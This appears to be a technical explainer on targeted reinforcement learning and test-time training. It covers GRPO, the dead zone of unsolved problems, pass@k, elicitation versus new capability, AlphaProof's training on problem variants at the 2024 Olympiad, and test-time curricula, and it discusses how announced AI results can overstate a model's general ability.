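# Targeted reinforcement learning on narrow families of research problems: hidden capability and inflated results

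## What targeted reinforcement learning is, and what can inflate a result

Targeted reinforcement learning trains an AI model on a particular problem, or on a narrow family of problems close to it, so that the model can solve that problem. Reinforcement learning lets a system act, scores what it does, and adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of language models usually apply it to thousands of assorted exercises, hoping that the model gets better at mathematics or programming as a whole. In the targeted version, they apply it to the problem they want solved, called the target problem, or to variants such as special cases, weaker claims and analogues. For example, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof trained on variants of single competition problems. When the training starts only after the model has received the target problem, it is called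 test-time training.

Targeted reinforcement learning can produce an answer that the model could not produce before. That is enough for someone who only wants the answer, but it makes the model's overall capability harder to judge, because a model that solved one problem after long training on similar problems may be hardly better than before at anything else. How far this concern applies depends on what the training can add to a model, which depends on how the training works.

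### How the training works

Most work in this field uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program rather than a person checks whether an answer is right. As *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines it, the program returns 1 if the model's final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise, and the model is trained to raise its average score. The program checks competition mathematics by comparing the final answer with a known one, and code by running it against a set of tests.

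An open research problem has no known answer to grade a model against, but a computer can still check a proof written in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that can be verified step by step. Someone states the claim in Lean, the model writes a proof, and the checker accepts or rejects it. That result can serve as the reward, even for a problem nobody has solved. The checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the claim as stated, so a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind.

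In each round of training, the model makes several independent attempts at the same problem. The attempts differ because the model picks each word partly at random. The checking program scores them. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the words of the better attempts become slightly more probable and the words of the worse ones slightly less. A training run consists of hundreds or thousands of these rounds.

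The size of each adjustment depends on the algorithm. A widely used one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt ought to do. GRPO drops the second model and compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

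A positive advantage makes the attempt more probable and a negative one makes it less so. Every word in the attempt gets the same advantage, which means that a useless detour on the way to a right answer gets reinforced along with the rest. The *DeepSeekMath* run used 64 attempts per question; many later experiments use eight. With eight attempts and a reward of 1 or 0, the formula gives these values:

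| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When only one attempt in a group succeeds, it gets a large advantage, but such successes are rare. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the average size of the advantage in a very large group is 2√(p(1 − p)). This is largest at p = ½, so *Learning on the Job* (2025) recommends training on questions that the current model gets right about half the time.

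### Why a problem the model never solves gives no signal

For hard problems, the first row of the table matters most. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem doesn't change the weights. A model therefore can't learn from a binary reward on a problem it never solves. The formula divides zero by zero in this case, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator. Some versions of GRPO skip the division, but their advantages are still zero.

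How often this happens depends on the success rate. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that a group of eight contains any success is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%, so training would have to visit the problem about 125 times, on average, before one group provided a signal. That one success would then have an advantage of 2.65. Training on such a problem should therefore show no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly this pattern, in which hard problems stay unsolved for many training steps and then abruptly become solved.

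Many problems that a model fails before training remain unsolved afterwards. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, failed all 64 attempts at 147 of 2,000 competition-style problems. After 1,200 steps of GRPO on the full set, it still failed all eight attempts at more than three quarters of the 147. If the run's batch size of 128 counts problems, each problem came up about 77 times, for some 610 attempts. A problem with a fixed success rate of one in 1,000 would then have had slightly less than an even chance of being solved even once during the run.

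More sampling helps when the success rate is one in 1,000, but not when it is zero, and it helps too little to matter when the rate is very near zero. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls this region the "dead zone". Researchers have two main ways around it.

One is to add easier related problems. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a puzzle whose difficulty they could set exactly. The model sees a list of connections that form a star, with several branches running out from a centre, and has to give the path from the centre to a named tip. With ten branches of length ten, a 1.5-billion-parameter model never succeeded, and plain reinforcement learning did not help. When half the training problems had five branches of length five, the same algorithm learned the hard version too. Some other easier problems did not help. With only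 two branches, the model learned to look down two branches and then commit to an answer, and with branches of length two, it learned to look the answer up in the list. Neither method worked on the hard version. But a mixture of all the sizes did work, so the experimenters did not need to know beforehand which size was useful.

A hint can also make a hard problem easier. Zhu and Han gave their small model the opening steps of a solution written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. On the 147 problems, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rose from 2.2% with no hint to 34.0% with a quarter of the solution and 85.4% with all of it. They then trained the model on 128 of these problems while withdrawing the hints, until it was solving many of them unaided.

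The other way is to reward partial progress. A program that passes seven tests out of ten gets a higher reward than one that passes two, so the failed attempts in a group no longer all get the same score. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to carry out long command-line tasks. Their first campaign used a binary reward and never improved on the starting model. After they switched to counting the checks that each attempt passed, the score on a benchmark of 89 held-out tasks rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. The runs with the new reward used a specially filtered pool of tasks, so the reward may not be the only thing that changed.

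A more tightly controlled comparison found less benefit from rewarding partial success. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a binary reward with the share of tests passed, holding everything else fixed, across three starting models and two algorithms. In their main set-up, the partial reward sped up early learning but did not raise final performance. Of the 3,521 training tasks in that set-up, both versions solved 2,650, both failed 774, and they differed on only 97. They suggest that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. A crude brute-force program can pass most tests without being a step towards a correct solution, while a sound program with one mistake may fail nearly all of them. When no attempt in a group fully succeeds, the adjustments from the partial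 successes largely cancel each other out.

Two of the methods Prakash and Buvanesh tried score each step of an attempt by how much it raises the chance of eventual success. Because no attempts succeeded, those scores were zero too. A partial-progress reward needs a measure of progress that does not depend on solving the problem. Some research problems have one, such as the size of a bound or the running time of a program, but a yes-or-no conjecture usually does not.

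### Counting attempts: pass@k

Whether a model "can solve" a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. The standard measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds. For a set of problems, researchers report the average. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a pass@8 of 0.8% and a pass@1,000 of about 63%, with no change to its weights.

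Nobody knows p exactly, so it has to come from a sample. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, recommend making n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counting the c correct ones, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no success. The obvious shortcut, putting the observed rate c/n into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, comes out too low on average. With one success in 200 attempts and k = 100, the estimator gives 50% and the shortcut 39%.

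A model can solve far more problems with many attempts at each than with one. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

If a model has any chance of solving a problem, its pass@k on that problem approaches 100% as k grows, so pass@k rewards guessing when answers are short. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) show a model reaching 100% on a set of probability questions with 8,192 attempts at each, when the test set had only 30 possible answers. They propose measuring the share of problems that a model solves in at least a stated percentage of attempts, such as 20% or 80%. Guessing is much less of a worry for full proofs in Lean, since a random string has practically no chance of passing the checker. Reliability still matters for these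 proofs, because a problem can count as solved whether the model finds a proof every time or once in 10,000 attempts.

### Elicitation and new capability

When training takes a model from failure to success, it may have elicited an ability the model already had, or it may have added something the starting model (the model before reinforcement learning) lacked. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through prompting, search or light training. A hidden capability is an ability that the model has but rarely or never shows under ordinary prompting.

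Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give the distinction a mathematical form. Much reinforcement learning includes a penalty for straying from the starting model. The best possible result of such training is

new probability of a response = old probability × e^(R/β) ÷ Z

where R is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The reward multiplies what was there already. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the odds of success grow by a factor of e^(1/β), and a β of about 0.145 is enough to turn one success in 1,000 into one in two. A response with probability zero stays at zero. This describes the end point of ideal training, of course, and an actual run has to stumble on the success before it can amplify it.

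A language model gives some minute probability to almost every string of words, so testing whether the starting model gives the solution any probability at all is uninformative. Li and Liu therefore consider the set of outputs a model can produce within a practical budget, which they call its "accessible support". Training that makes outputs already in this set more frequent is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set creates capability.

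Under this definition, whether a result counts as a new capability or as elicitation depends on the number of attempts allowed. Suppose training makes the once-in-1,000 model reliable. An observer who had given the starting model eight attempts would almost certainly have seen only failures and would report a new capability, while one who had given it several thousand would have seen successes and would report elicitation. Zhu and Han's 147 problems are a real example. The model had failed each of them 64 times, yet fresh groups of eight attempts contained a success 2.2% of the time, or roughly one success in 360 attempts if the chances were spread evenly.

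The length allowed for each answer also affects which problems the starting model appears able to solve. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) notes that hitting the length limit doesn't prove that the model lacks the reasoning for a problem. So the claim that "the starting model could not do this" is incomplete without the number of attempts, the length limit and the prompt. Researchers also dispute how often RLVR does more than elicit abilities the starting model already had: Yue and colleagues found that starting models overtook their trained versions once both had enough attempts, while *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that models gained the ability to solve some problems and lost it for others.

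### What an announced result can reflect

A correct proof stays correct whatever produced it. If the statement is the right one and Lean accepts the proof, the theorem holds, whether the model found it at the first attempt or the millionth, and whether or not it had trained for months on nothing else. What can be inflated is the inference from the proof to the model. An announced result can reflect any mixture of five things:

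- General ability. The model would do about as well on other problems of similar difficulty, with no special preparation. Most readers of an announcement take this to be its meaning.
- Targeted training on the problem or its variants. Developers may not disclose it, and their silence is not evidence that it took place.
- Search compute, meaning the number and length of the attempts. Codex went from 28.8% to 70.2% on this alone.
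- The choice of problems reported. The number that counts is the denominator: how many problems the developer attempted, including those that went unsolved. A system with a 1% chance on each of 500 open problems will solve about five of them, and a list of those five looks exactly like the record of a system that tried five and solved them all.
- Human help, which includes choosing a promising problem, suggesting a line of attack, breaking the task into lemmas and pointing out errors. The hints in Zhu and Han's experiment came from another model, but they give an idea of the scale: the first quarter of a solution raised the success rate about fifteenfold.

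Outsiders can't easily tell these apart, and finding one of the five doesn't rule out another. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, warn that even ordinary benchmark gains, which are measured on a fixed list of problems, may come from peculiarities of a training pipeline and not from better reasoning. Zhu and Han trained on only 128 problems, and their model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition that was not in the training set, rose from 23.2% to 32.5%. Its score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 34.9% to 36.1%. The narrow training improved the model's ability beyond the problems it used, by a fair amount in mathematics and very little outside it.

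## AlphaProof: training on variants of one competition problem

Programs that play chess or Go can learn through self-play, or playing against themselves. The opponent is always about as strong as the player, so the games get harder as the program improves. A theorem prover has no opponent. It faces a fixed statement, and if that statement is too hard, it has no easier one to start with. As a substitute for self-play, *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) proposed giving the prover many extra statements, ranging from easy to hard, without their proofs. AlphaProof later applied the same idea to a single problem.

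### OpenAI's graded statements

The OpenAI team trained a 774-million-parameter language model by expert iteration. The model searches for Lean proofs of the statements in the stock, the proofs that Lean accepts become training data, and the retrained model searches again. As in RLVR, behaviour that led to success becomes more likely. Each round should let the model prove slightly harder statements, and those proofs then help it prove even harder ones.

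To test this, the team wrote a generator that builds inequalities by combining well-known ones, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, to a chosen depth. It produced 5,600 statements, 800 at each depth from zero to six. The team supplied proofs for only 100 additional statements, all easy. At depth six, a model retrained between rounds of search proved six of the 800 statements, while a model that kept searching without retraining proved none.

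The team then aimed the method at a benchmark, miniF2F, a collection of competition problems written in Lean. They translated 327 exercises by hand, mostly from textbooks for competition entrants, and checked that none was in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes the hardest of the added statements as similar to the benchmark, so this was targeted training on a family of problems, openly disclosed. The announcement compares a score of 41.2% with an earlier record of 29.3%. The paper's own figures allow a finer breakdown:

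| Model | miniF2F validation problems, pass@8 | Held-out theorems from Lean's library, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before expert iteration | 35.5% | 56.3% |
| After expert iteration on library theorems | 38.3% | 62.6% |
| After expert iteration with the inequalities and exercises added | 41.2% | 61.7% |

About half of the gain over the old record came before expert iteration began, and the old record was set with a smaller search budget. The added statements raised the score on competition problems by 2.9 points, while the score on library theorems fell by 0.9.

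Polu and colleagues also estimated how many library theorems the model would have proved without retraining if all the extra compute had gone into more proof attempts. The retrained model still proved more, and its advantage grew with compute. The full run took about 2,000 A100-days, enough for some 480,000 proof searches at 0.1 chip-hours each. Even so, the final model could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning, and people had to pick and translate the competition exercises.

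### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024 but did not publish the full method until 12 November 2025, in a *Nature* paper by Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues that Nature Asia (2025) summarised for the press. Until then, outsiders had only a blog post and interviews.

AlphaProof treats a proof in Lean as a one-player game. The position is the list of goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a command such as "use induction on n" or "simplify both sides". Lean either rejects the tactic or carries it out and returns the goals that remain. AlphaProof wins when none are left.

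*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes the system step by step. A neural network takes the current position in the proof as input and outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability for each tactic that might come next. The value estimates how far the position is from a finished proof. It is close to zero when the proof is nearly done and strongly negative when much remains or the current line is a dead end.

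The network alone isn't reliable enough to write a long proof, so AlphaProof combines it with a tree search adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. Starting from the theorem, the search repeatedly picks a promising line, has the network propose tactics at the end of it, runs them in Lean, and passes the value of the new position back up the line. To choose between tactics, it uses a rule close to AlphaZero's, which in its standard form gives each one the score

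average value found so far + c × policy probability × √(visits to the position) ÷ (1 + visits to the tactic)

where c is a constant. The first term favours tactics that have worked well. The second favours tactics that the network likes but the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as the visits add up.

Proofs need one change to this scheme. A tactic can split a goal into parts, for example "prove A" and "prove B", which must all be proved. The search works first on the part with the worst value, because if that part can't be proved, effort on the others is wasted.

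### The main training

According to Chen and Jiang, the network first trained on code and mathematical text totaling hundreds of billions of tokens (words and pieces of words). It then learned to imitate the steps of human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Reinforcement learning came last and needed far more statements than people had written in Lean. The developers therefore fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. It produced some 80 million statements from about a million problems.

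Many of those translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical statement. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so even a false one can yield a verified result to learn from. OpenAI's 327 exercises had to be translated by hand, one at a time. AlphaProof had a practically unlimited supply of statements, though nobody knew how useful any given one would be for training.

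A scheduling program assigned the statements, giving priority to those that AlphaProof had not yet solved or solved only some of the time. It allotted more search to statements that AlphaProof had repeatedly failed to solve. This resembles the advice to train on questions that the model gets right about half the time, but the scheduler also kept assigning unsolved statements. According to Chen and Jiang, this training took tens of thousands of TPU-days. A TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

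### Training on variants of the target

Even after this training, AlphaProof could fail on a hard Olympiad problem, and it then moved to the test-time stage. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) says only that AlphaProof kept training during the contest, learning from its proofs of variants it had generated of the contest problems, until it found a complete solution.

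Chen and Jiang describe the steps. A language model writes variants of the target problem, which can be simplified versions, generalisations, or analogues in another setting. A program adds more by slightly changing the assumptions. A copy of the generally trained network then repeats the earlier cycle of search and reinforcement, using only the variants and the target. AlphaProof therefore generates its practice problems, whereas other methods select existing ones or train on the target alone.

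Because the target stays in the set, the system keeps trying it as the network changes. Until an attempt succeeds, the only proofs to reinforce are those of the variants. The stage depends on some variants being easy enough to prove at once and others being close enough to the target that their proofs help with it.

An invented example shows how that might go. Suppose the target is Nesbitt's inequality: for positive numbers a, b and c,

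a/(b + c) + b/(c + a) + c/(a + b) ≥ 3/2

AlphaProof would not need special training for a problem this easy, but a plausible chain of variants would be:

1. The special case b = c = 1, which reads a/2 + 2/(a + 1) ≥ 3/2. Clearing denominators turns it into (a − 1)² ≥ 0.
2. A weaker claim, that the sum is greater than 1. Each fraction grows smaller if a + b + c replaces its denominator, and the three smaller fractions add up to exactly 1.
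3. A false strengthening, that the sum is always strictly greater than 3/2. Setting a = b = c disproves it and reveals where equality holds.
4. A related inequality, (x + y + z)(1/x + 1/y + 1/z) ≥ 9 for positive x, y and z.
5. The target. Putting x = b + c, y = c + a and z = a + b into the fourth statement and subtracting 3 from each side, after halving, gives the result.

A prover that started with the target would have to find both the substitution and the related inequality in one attempt. A prover that has already proved the fourth statement is more likely to try the steps that lead to it. Nobody has to specify which variants are useful, and most of them may not be.

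The actual sets of variants were far bigger. DAIR.AI's summary of the *Nature* paper, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, puts them at hundreds of thousands of variants, while other summaries put them at millions. At the 2024 Olympiad the stage ran for up to three days on a problem. The amount of compute it used is less certain. Chen and Jiang say several TPU-days per problem, which seems too low, because six TPU-days divided among 200,000 variants would allow less than three seconds of chip time for each, including the search.

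### Why training might beat more search

AlphaProof could also have used the three days of compute for a longer search, without training the network. In *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2024) explains why that might be wasteful. When a model makes independent attempts at a proof, it can't use what it found in one attempt in the next. A tree search does a little better, because attempts share their opening moves. But the search may have trouble with a goal in one branch, then have the same trouble with a similar goal in another. Storing solved goals helps only when exactly the same goal comes up again. Training changes the network, so after a trick works in one position, the network is more likely to try it in similar ones.

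Rute wrote this within days of the announcement, when he could only guess at the method, and he said he hoped the paper would test the point. He later added second-hand evidence from a podcast in which DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli described variants that restrict a problem to even numbers, rational numbers or numbers below some limit. Kohli also said that earlier approaches could not solve these problems with months of computing. But that compares AlphaProof with older systems, which differed from it in more than the test-time stage.

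DAIR.AI's summary reports a gain of 15 percentage points over tree search alone. This is a large effect, since it concerns problems that remained unsolved after the main training. But the figure doesn't separate the effect of learning from that of extra compute. Separating them would require giving the search without training the same number of TPU-days as the search with it. The estimate by Polu and colleagues is the closest to such a test in this line of work. It favours training, but it concerns a much smaller model that was learning from a general library rather than from variants of one problem.

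### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems, worth seven points each. In July 2024 Google DeepMind entered AlphaProof together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, chair of that year's problem selection committee, marked the solutions by the contest's rules.

| Problem | Area | Answer to find before proving? | Result | Points |
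|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Yes | AlphaProof solved it | 7 |
| 2 | Number theory | Yes | AlphaProof solved it | 7 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | No | Unsolved | 0 |
| 4 | Geometry | No | AlphaGeometry 2 solved it | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Yes | Unsolved | 0 |
| 6 | Algebra | Yes | AlphaProof solved it | 7 |

The total of 28 was in the silver-medal range, one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. Only five contestants solved Problem 6, the hardest of the contest. Gowers called one of the program's constructions "very impressive, and well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

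Other systems and people did part of the work. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. Four of the problems also ask for an unknown answer, such as all pairs of numbers with some property, whereas a Lean proof needs a definite claim. According to a passage from the *Nature* paper, quoted in a thread opened by Wieser (2025), *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general model that could also run Python code, proposed hundreds of candidates for these problems, and the right answer was among them every time. AlphaProof could then try to prove or disprove the candidates. The published proof of Problem 2 therefore starts from the claim that (1, 1) is the only solution, without showing how to find that answer.

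### The comparison with contestants

Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, an average of an hour and a half per problem. The systems solved one problem within minutes, presumably the geometry problem, which AlphaGeometry 2 solved in 19 seconds. The others took up to three days, 48 times a contestant's average, presumably with many chips working at once. Under the contest's time limit, the score would have been lower than 28, and how much lower depends on how long each problem took. Whether the system "achieved the standard of a silver medallist" therefore depends on whether that standard includes the time limit.

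There is a case for ignoring the time limit. It exists for practical reasons, and mathematicians don't value a proof less because it took three days. Elapsed time is also a poor measure for a computer, since spreading the same work over more chips shortens it without making the system more capable. Contestants may have practiced for thousands of hours, and they learn to try small cases when stuck. As Kevin Lacker said in the discussion with Rute, a person facing a formula in n will try n = 1, 2 and 3 first.

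But a contestant has to do all that inside the session. AlphaProof's last stage prepared it for one problem whose text it already had, whereas practice before a competition prepares a contestant for any problem that might come up. Contestants may not take Problem 6 away, work through a few hundred thousand exercises based on it, and submit a solution on the third day. The three-day solutions are therefore not evidence of what AlphaProof can do with unfamiliar problems at short notice, which is what a medal certifies.

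### What the result showed about the model

The result was strong evidence about the procedure as a whole. The organisers chose the problems, so DeepMind could not have reported only its successes. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, and Lean checked the proofs. The same method produced variants for problems in different areas, without a mathematician designing exercises for each one.

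The Olympiad result is much weaker evidence of what the network could do before the test-time stage. Chen and Jiang write that this stage often finds strategies that the general model could not find even after days of searching. If so, the general model's success rate on those problems was very low, though possibly not zero. So the result, like Polu and colleagues' depth-six inequalities, doesn't show whether training elicited an existing ability or added a new one.

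One success also doesn't show how reliable the procedure is. In February 2026, Thomas Moulin asked in Wieser's thread why a chart in the *Nature* paper marks Problem 2 of 2024 as unsolved when the paper also includes AlphaProof's complete proof of it. Nobody had replied by the end of the month. The chart may come from a separate run, in which case the system solved the problem once and failed to solve it another time.

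*AlphaProof and the IMO*, a commentary written before the 2025 contest, argues that AlphaProof missed the medium and hard problems that needed deeper understanding and more creativity. It suggests that such systems may only be able to grind out essentially straightforward solutions. Gowers's reaction to the construction suggests otherwise. AlphaProof also failed on only two problems, both in combinatorics, so it was hard to tell whether it lacked creativity or was weak in that subject. Chen and Jiang describe a different limit that matters more for research. Olympiad problems use only concepts that Mathlib already contains, while frontier research often needs new definitions, which a generator of variants can't easily supply.

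Per-problem training can also happen by accident. Rute raised this possibility about DeepSeek-Prover, another Lean system, whose developers had collected large numbers of problems from the web for reinforcement learning. If the collection included ordinary-language versions of the miniF2F test problems, the model had already tried those problems many times during training, and its score would partly reflect that practice. Rute said this might be too cynical and that he had not checked. AlphaProof's developers at least disclosed their test-time training, so readers knew what the Olympiad score included.

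### Later systems

By 2025, the leading results came from other methods. Models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at that year's IMO. A participant in Wieser's thread noted that Google's entry, a Gemini model, wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without Lean. He also asked whether DeepMind had tried AlphaProof on the 2025 problems, but got no answer. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with that team, attributes the team's result to general-purpose techniques for using more compute while answering. It describes models that can reason for around 100 minutes, which is about the time a contestant has for one problem and far less than AlphaProof's three days.

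Systems built on Lean also advanced. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, at gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO. It also reports that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The paper describes these systems too briefly to show whether any of them trained on the problems they were solving, so their results are weaker evidence that the test-time stage had become unnecessary.

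According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their AI systems had solved the 2026 contest with perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. The companies received the problems after the contestants sat the exam and had to return solutions by a deadline. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, then gave the same six problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points out of 42 for each. Das was using models built by others, so they were unlikely to have had the days of training on variants of each question that AlphaProof needed to solve three problems two years earlier.

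## Test-time curricula: selecting training problems close to a target

AlphaProof generated its own practice problems, but a system can also train for a target by searching large collections of problems that people have already written. *Learning on the Job* describes a system that receives a set of target problems without their answers, selects related problems from a pool, and runs reinforcement learning on them. Its developers call the selection a test-time curriculum. The pool problems come with answers or tests, so a program can score the attempts. The experiments also compare this method with the same amount of training on randomly chosen problems, a comparison that AlphaProof's record lacks.

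### How the system measures relevance

The pool combines three public collections of mathematics problems, six of programming problems and one of questions from many subjects. The system feeds each problem's description to Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and records the model's internal state at the end of the text as a list of numbers. It measures the similarity of two problems by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

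*Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues, 2024) shows that choosing the training data most similar to the target tends to select redundant material. In its example, a prompt asks for Michael Jordan's age and number of children. The two most similar statements give his age and his date of birth, and neither mentions children. The paper's selection rule, SIFT, picks one statement about his age and one about his children. *Learning on the Job* uses SIFT to choose problems.

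SIFT estimates how much uncertainty about the target would remain after training on a given selection:

remaining uncertainty = k(t, t) − k_Xᵀ (K_X + λI)⁻¹ k_X

Here t is the target, k is the similarity, X is the set of problems selected so far, k_X lists the similarity of each selected problem to the target, K_X is the table of similarities among the selected problems, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant. The system adds problems one at a time, each time choosing the one that lowers this number most.

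An invented example shows how the rule avoids repeats. Suppose A and B are identical problems, each with a similarity of 0.8 to the target. Problem C has a similarity of 0.6 to the target and 0 to A. Every problem has a similarity of 1 to itself, and λ is 0.1, as in the experiments. The uncertainty starts at 1, and selecting A lowers it to 0.42. Adding B would lower it only to 0.39, while adding C lowers it to 0.09, so the system takes C even though B is closer to the target. If λ were above about 2.6, the system would take B instead. Raising λ therefore shifts the selection from variety towards relevance.

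Hübotter and colleagues also prove that the remaining uncertainty shrinks as the selection grows, but only to a minimum that depends on the pool. If nothing in the pool is relevant to some part of the target, no selection from it can help with that part.

*Learning on the Job* shows the first ten problems of a curriculum selected for one 2025 AIME question. The question is about an 11-sided polygon, and the solver must write a length in the form (m√n − p)/q and then find m + n + p + q. Most of the ten problems are also geometry, but the others are about a ping-pong tournament, the scores at a mathematics tryout and a bakery. Eight of the ten require the solver to write the answer in a set form and combine its integers, so the similarity measure seems to depend on a question's phrasing as well as its mathematics. The fifth and eighth problems are identical, so SIFT discourages repeats but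 doesn't exclude them. Before training, Qwen3-8B abandoned its solution partway through and guessed 80. After 250 training steps on this curriculum, it worked out the correct answer, 19.

### Difficulty and the training loop

A relevant problem can still be too hard to provide a signal. For weak models, the researchers therefore add a filter that admits only problems with an estimated success rate between 20% and 60%. The first estimates are Qwen3-8B's success rates. After each batch, the system replaces the estimates for the problems in it with their observed success rates, then multiplies the estimated odds of success on every other problem by the overall odds of success in the batch. If 60% of the attempts in a batch succeed, the factor is 1.5, and a problem rated at 30% moves up to 39%. The filter raised the average mathematics score of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The researchers think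 it helps mainly when the problem pool is badly matched to the model's level. Their standard runs select on relevance alone.

A standard run goes through 1,000 selected problems twice, eight at a time, with 16 attempts at each problem on each pass. That makes 250 training steps and 32,000 attempts. The algorithm is GRPO, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A correct answer scores about 1 and a wrong one 0. An answer that the checking program cannot read loses half a point, unless the attempt reached the 8,192-token limit.

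GRPO caps how far a single update can raise or lower the probability of a word. When the two caps were equal, the model's attempts soon became too alike and its accuracy stayed poor. Raising the upper cap from 0.2 to 0.28 kept the attempts varied, and accuracy improved greatly. The comparison runs also used the higher cap, so it doesn't explain any advantage of targeted training over general training.

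### Targeted and general training at the same budget

For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with the same settings on problems drawn at random from the whole pool. The table gives pass@1 for Qwen3-8B in its "non-thinking" mode, which skips the long reasoning the model can otherwise write before answering. Codeforces, CodeElo and LiveCodeBench are programming benchmarks, MATH500 contains competition mathematics, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions with four options each.

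| Benchmark | Starting model | General training | Targeted training | Added by targeting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.7% | 41.7% | 50.8% | 9.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 38.3% | 41.7% | 3.3 |
| MATH500 | 69.6% | 82.5% | 85.1% | 2.6 |
| Codeforces | 20.9% | 27.8% | 33.4% | 5.5 |
| CodeElo | 13.7% | 22.7% | 29.3% | 6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.6% | 26.0% | 27.3% | 1.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.1% | 56.5% | 58.4% | 1.9 |

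Targeted training raised scores by 15.3 points on average, and general training alone raised them by 10.9. So roughly 70% of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself, and 30% from choosing the problems. Someone who compared only the starting model's scores with those after targeted training would greatly overestimate the effect of targeting.

Some of the differences are also small enough to be noise. The AIME has 30 questions and the researchers scored four attempts at each, so the 3.3 points on AIME 2025 amount to four extra correct answers out of 120. The overall pattern is more convincing, because targeted training beat general training in 18 of 21 cases across these seven benchmarks and three starting models. On five easier benchmarks, with two models, it did better in only six of ten cases.

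Targeted training could do better simply because a curriculum for a programming benchmark consists mostly of programming problems. The researchers checked this by training on random problems from the programming part of the pool. This produced only a fraction of the improvement on Codeforces and CodeElo, so the choice of individual problems mattered too. A similar check for mathematics would show how much of the AIME gain comes from the subject alone.

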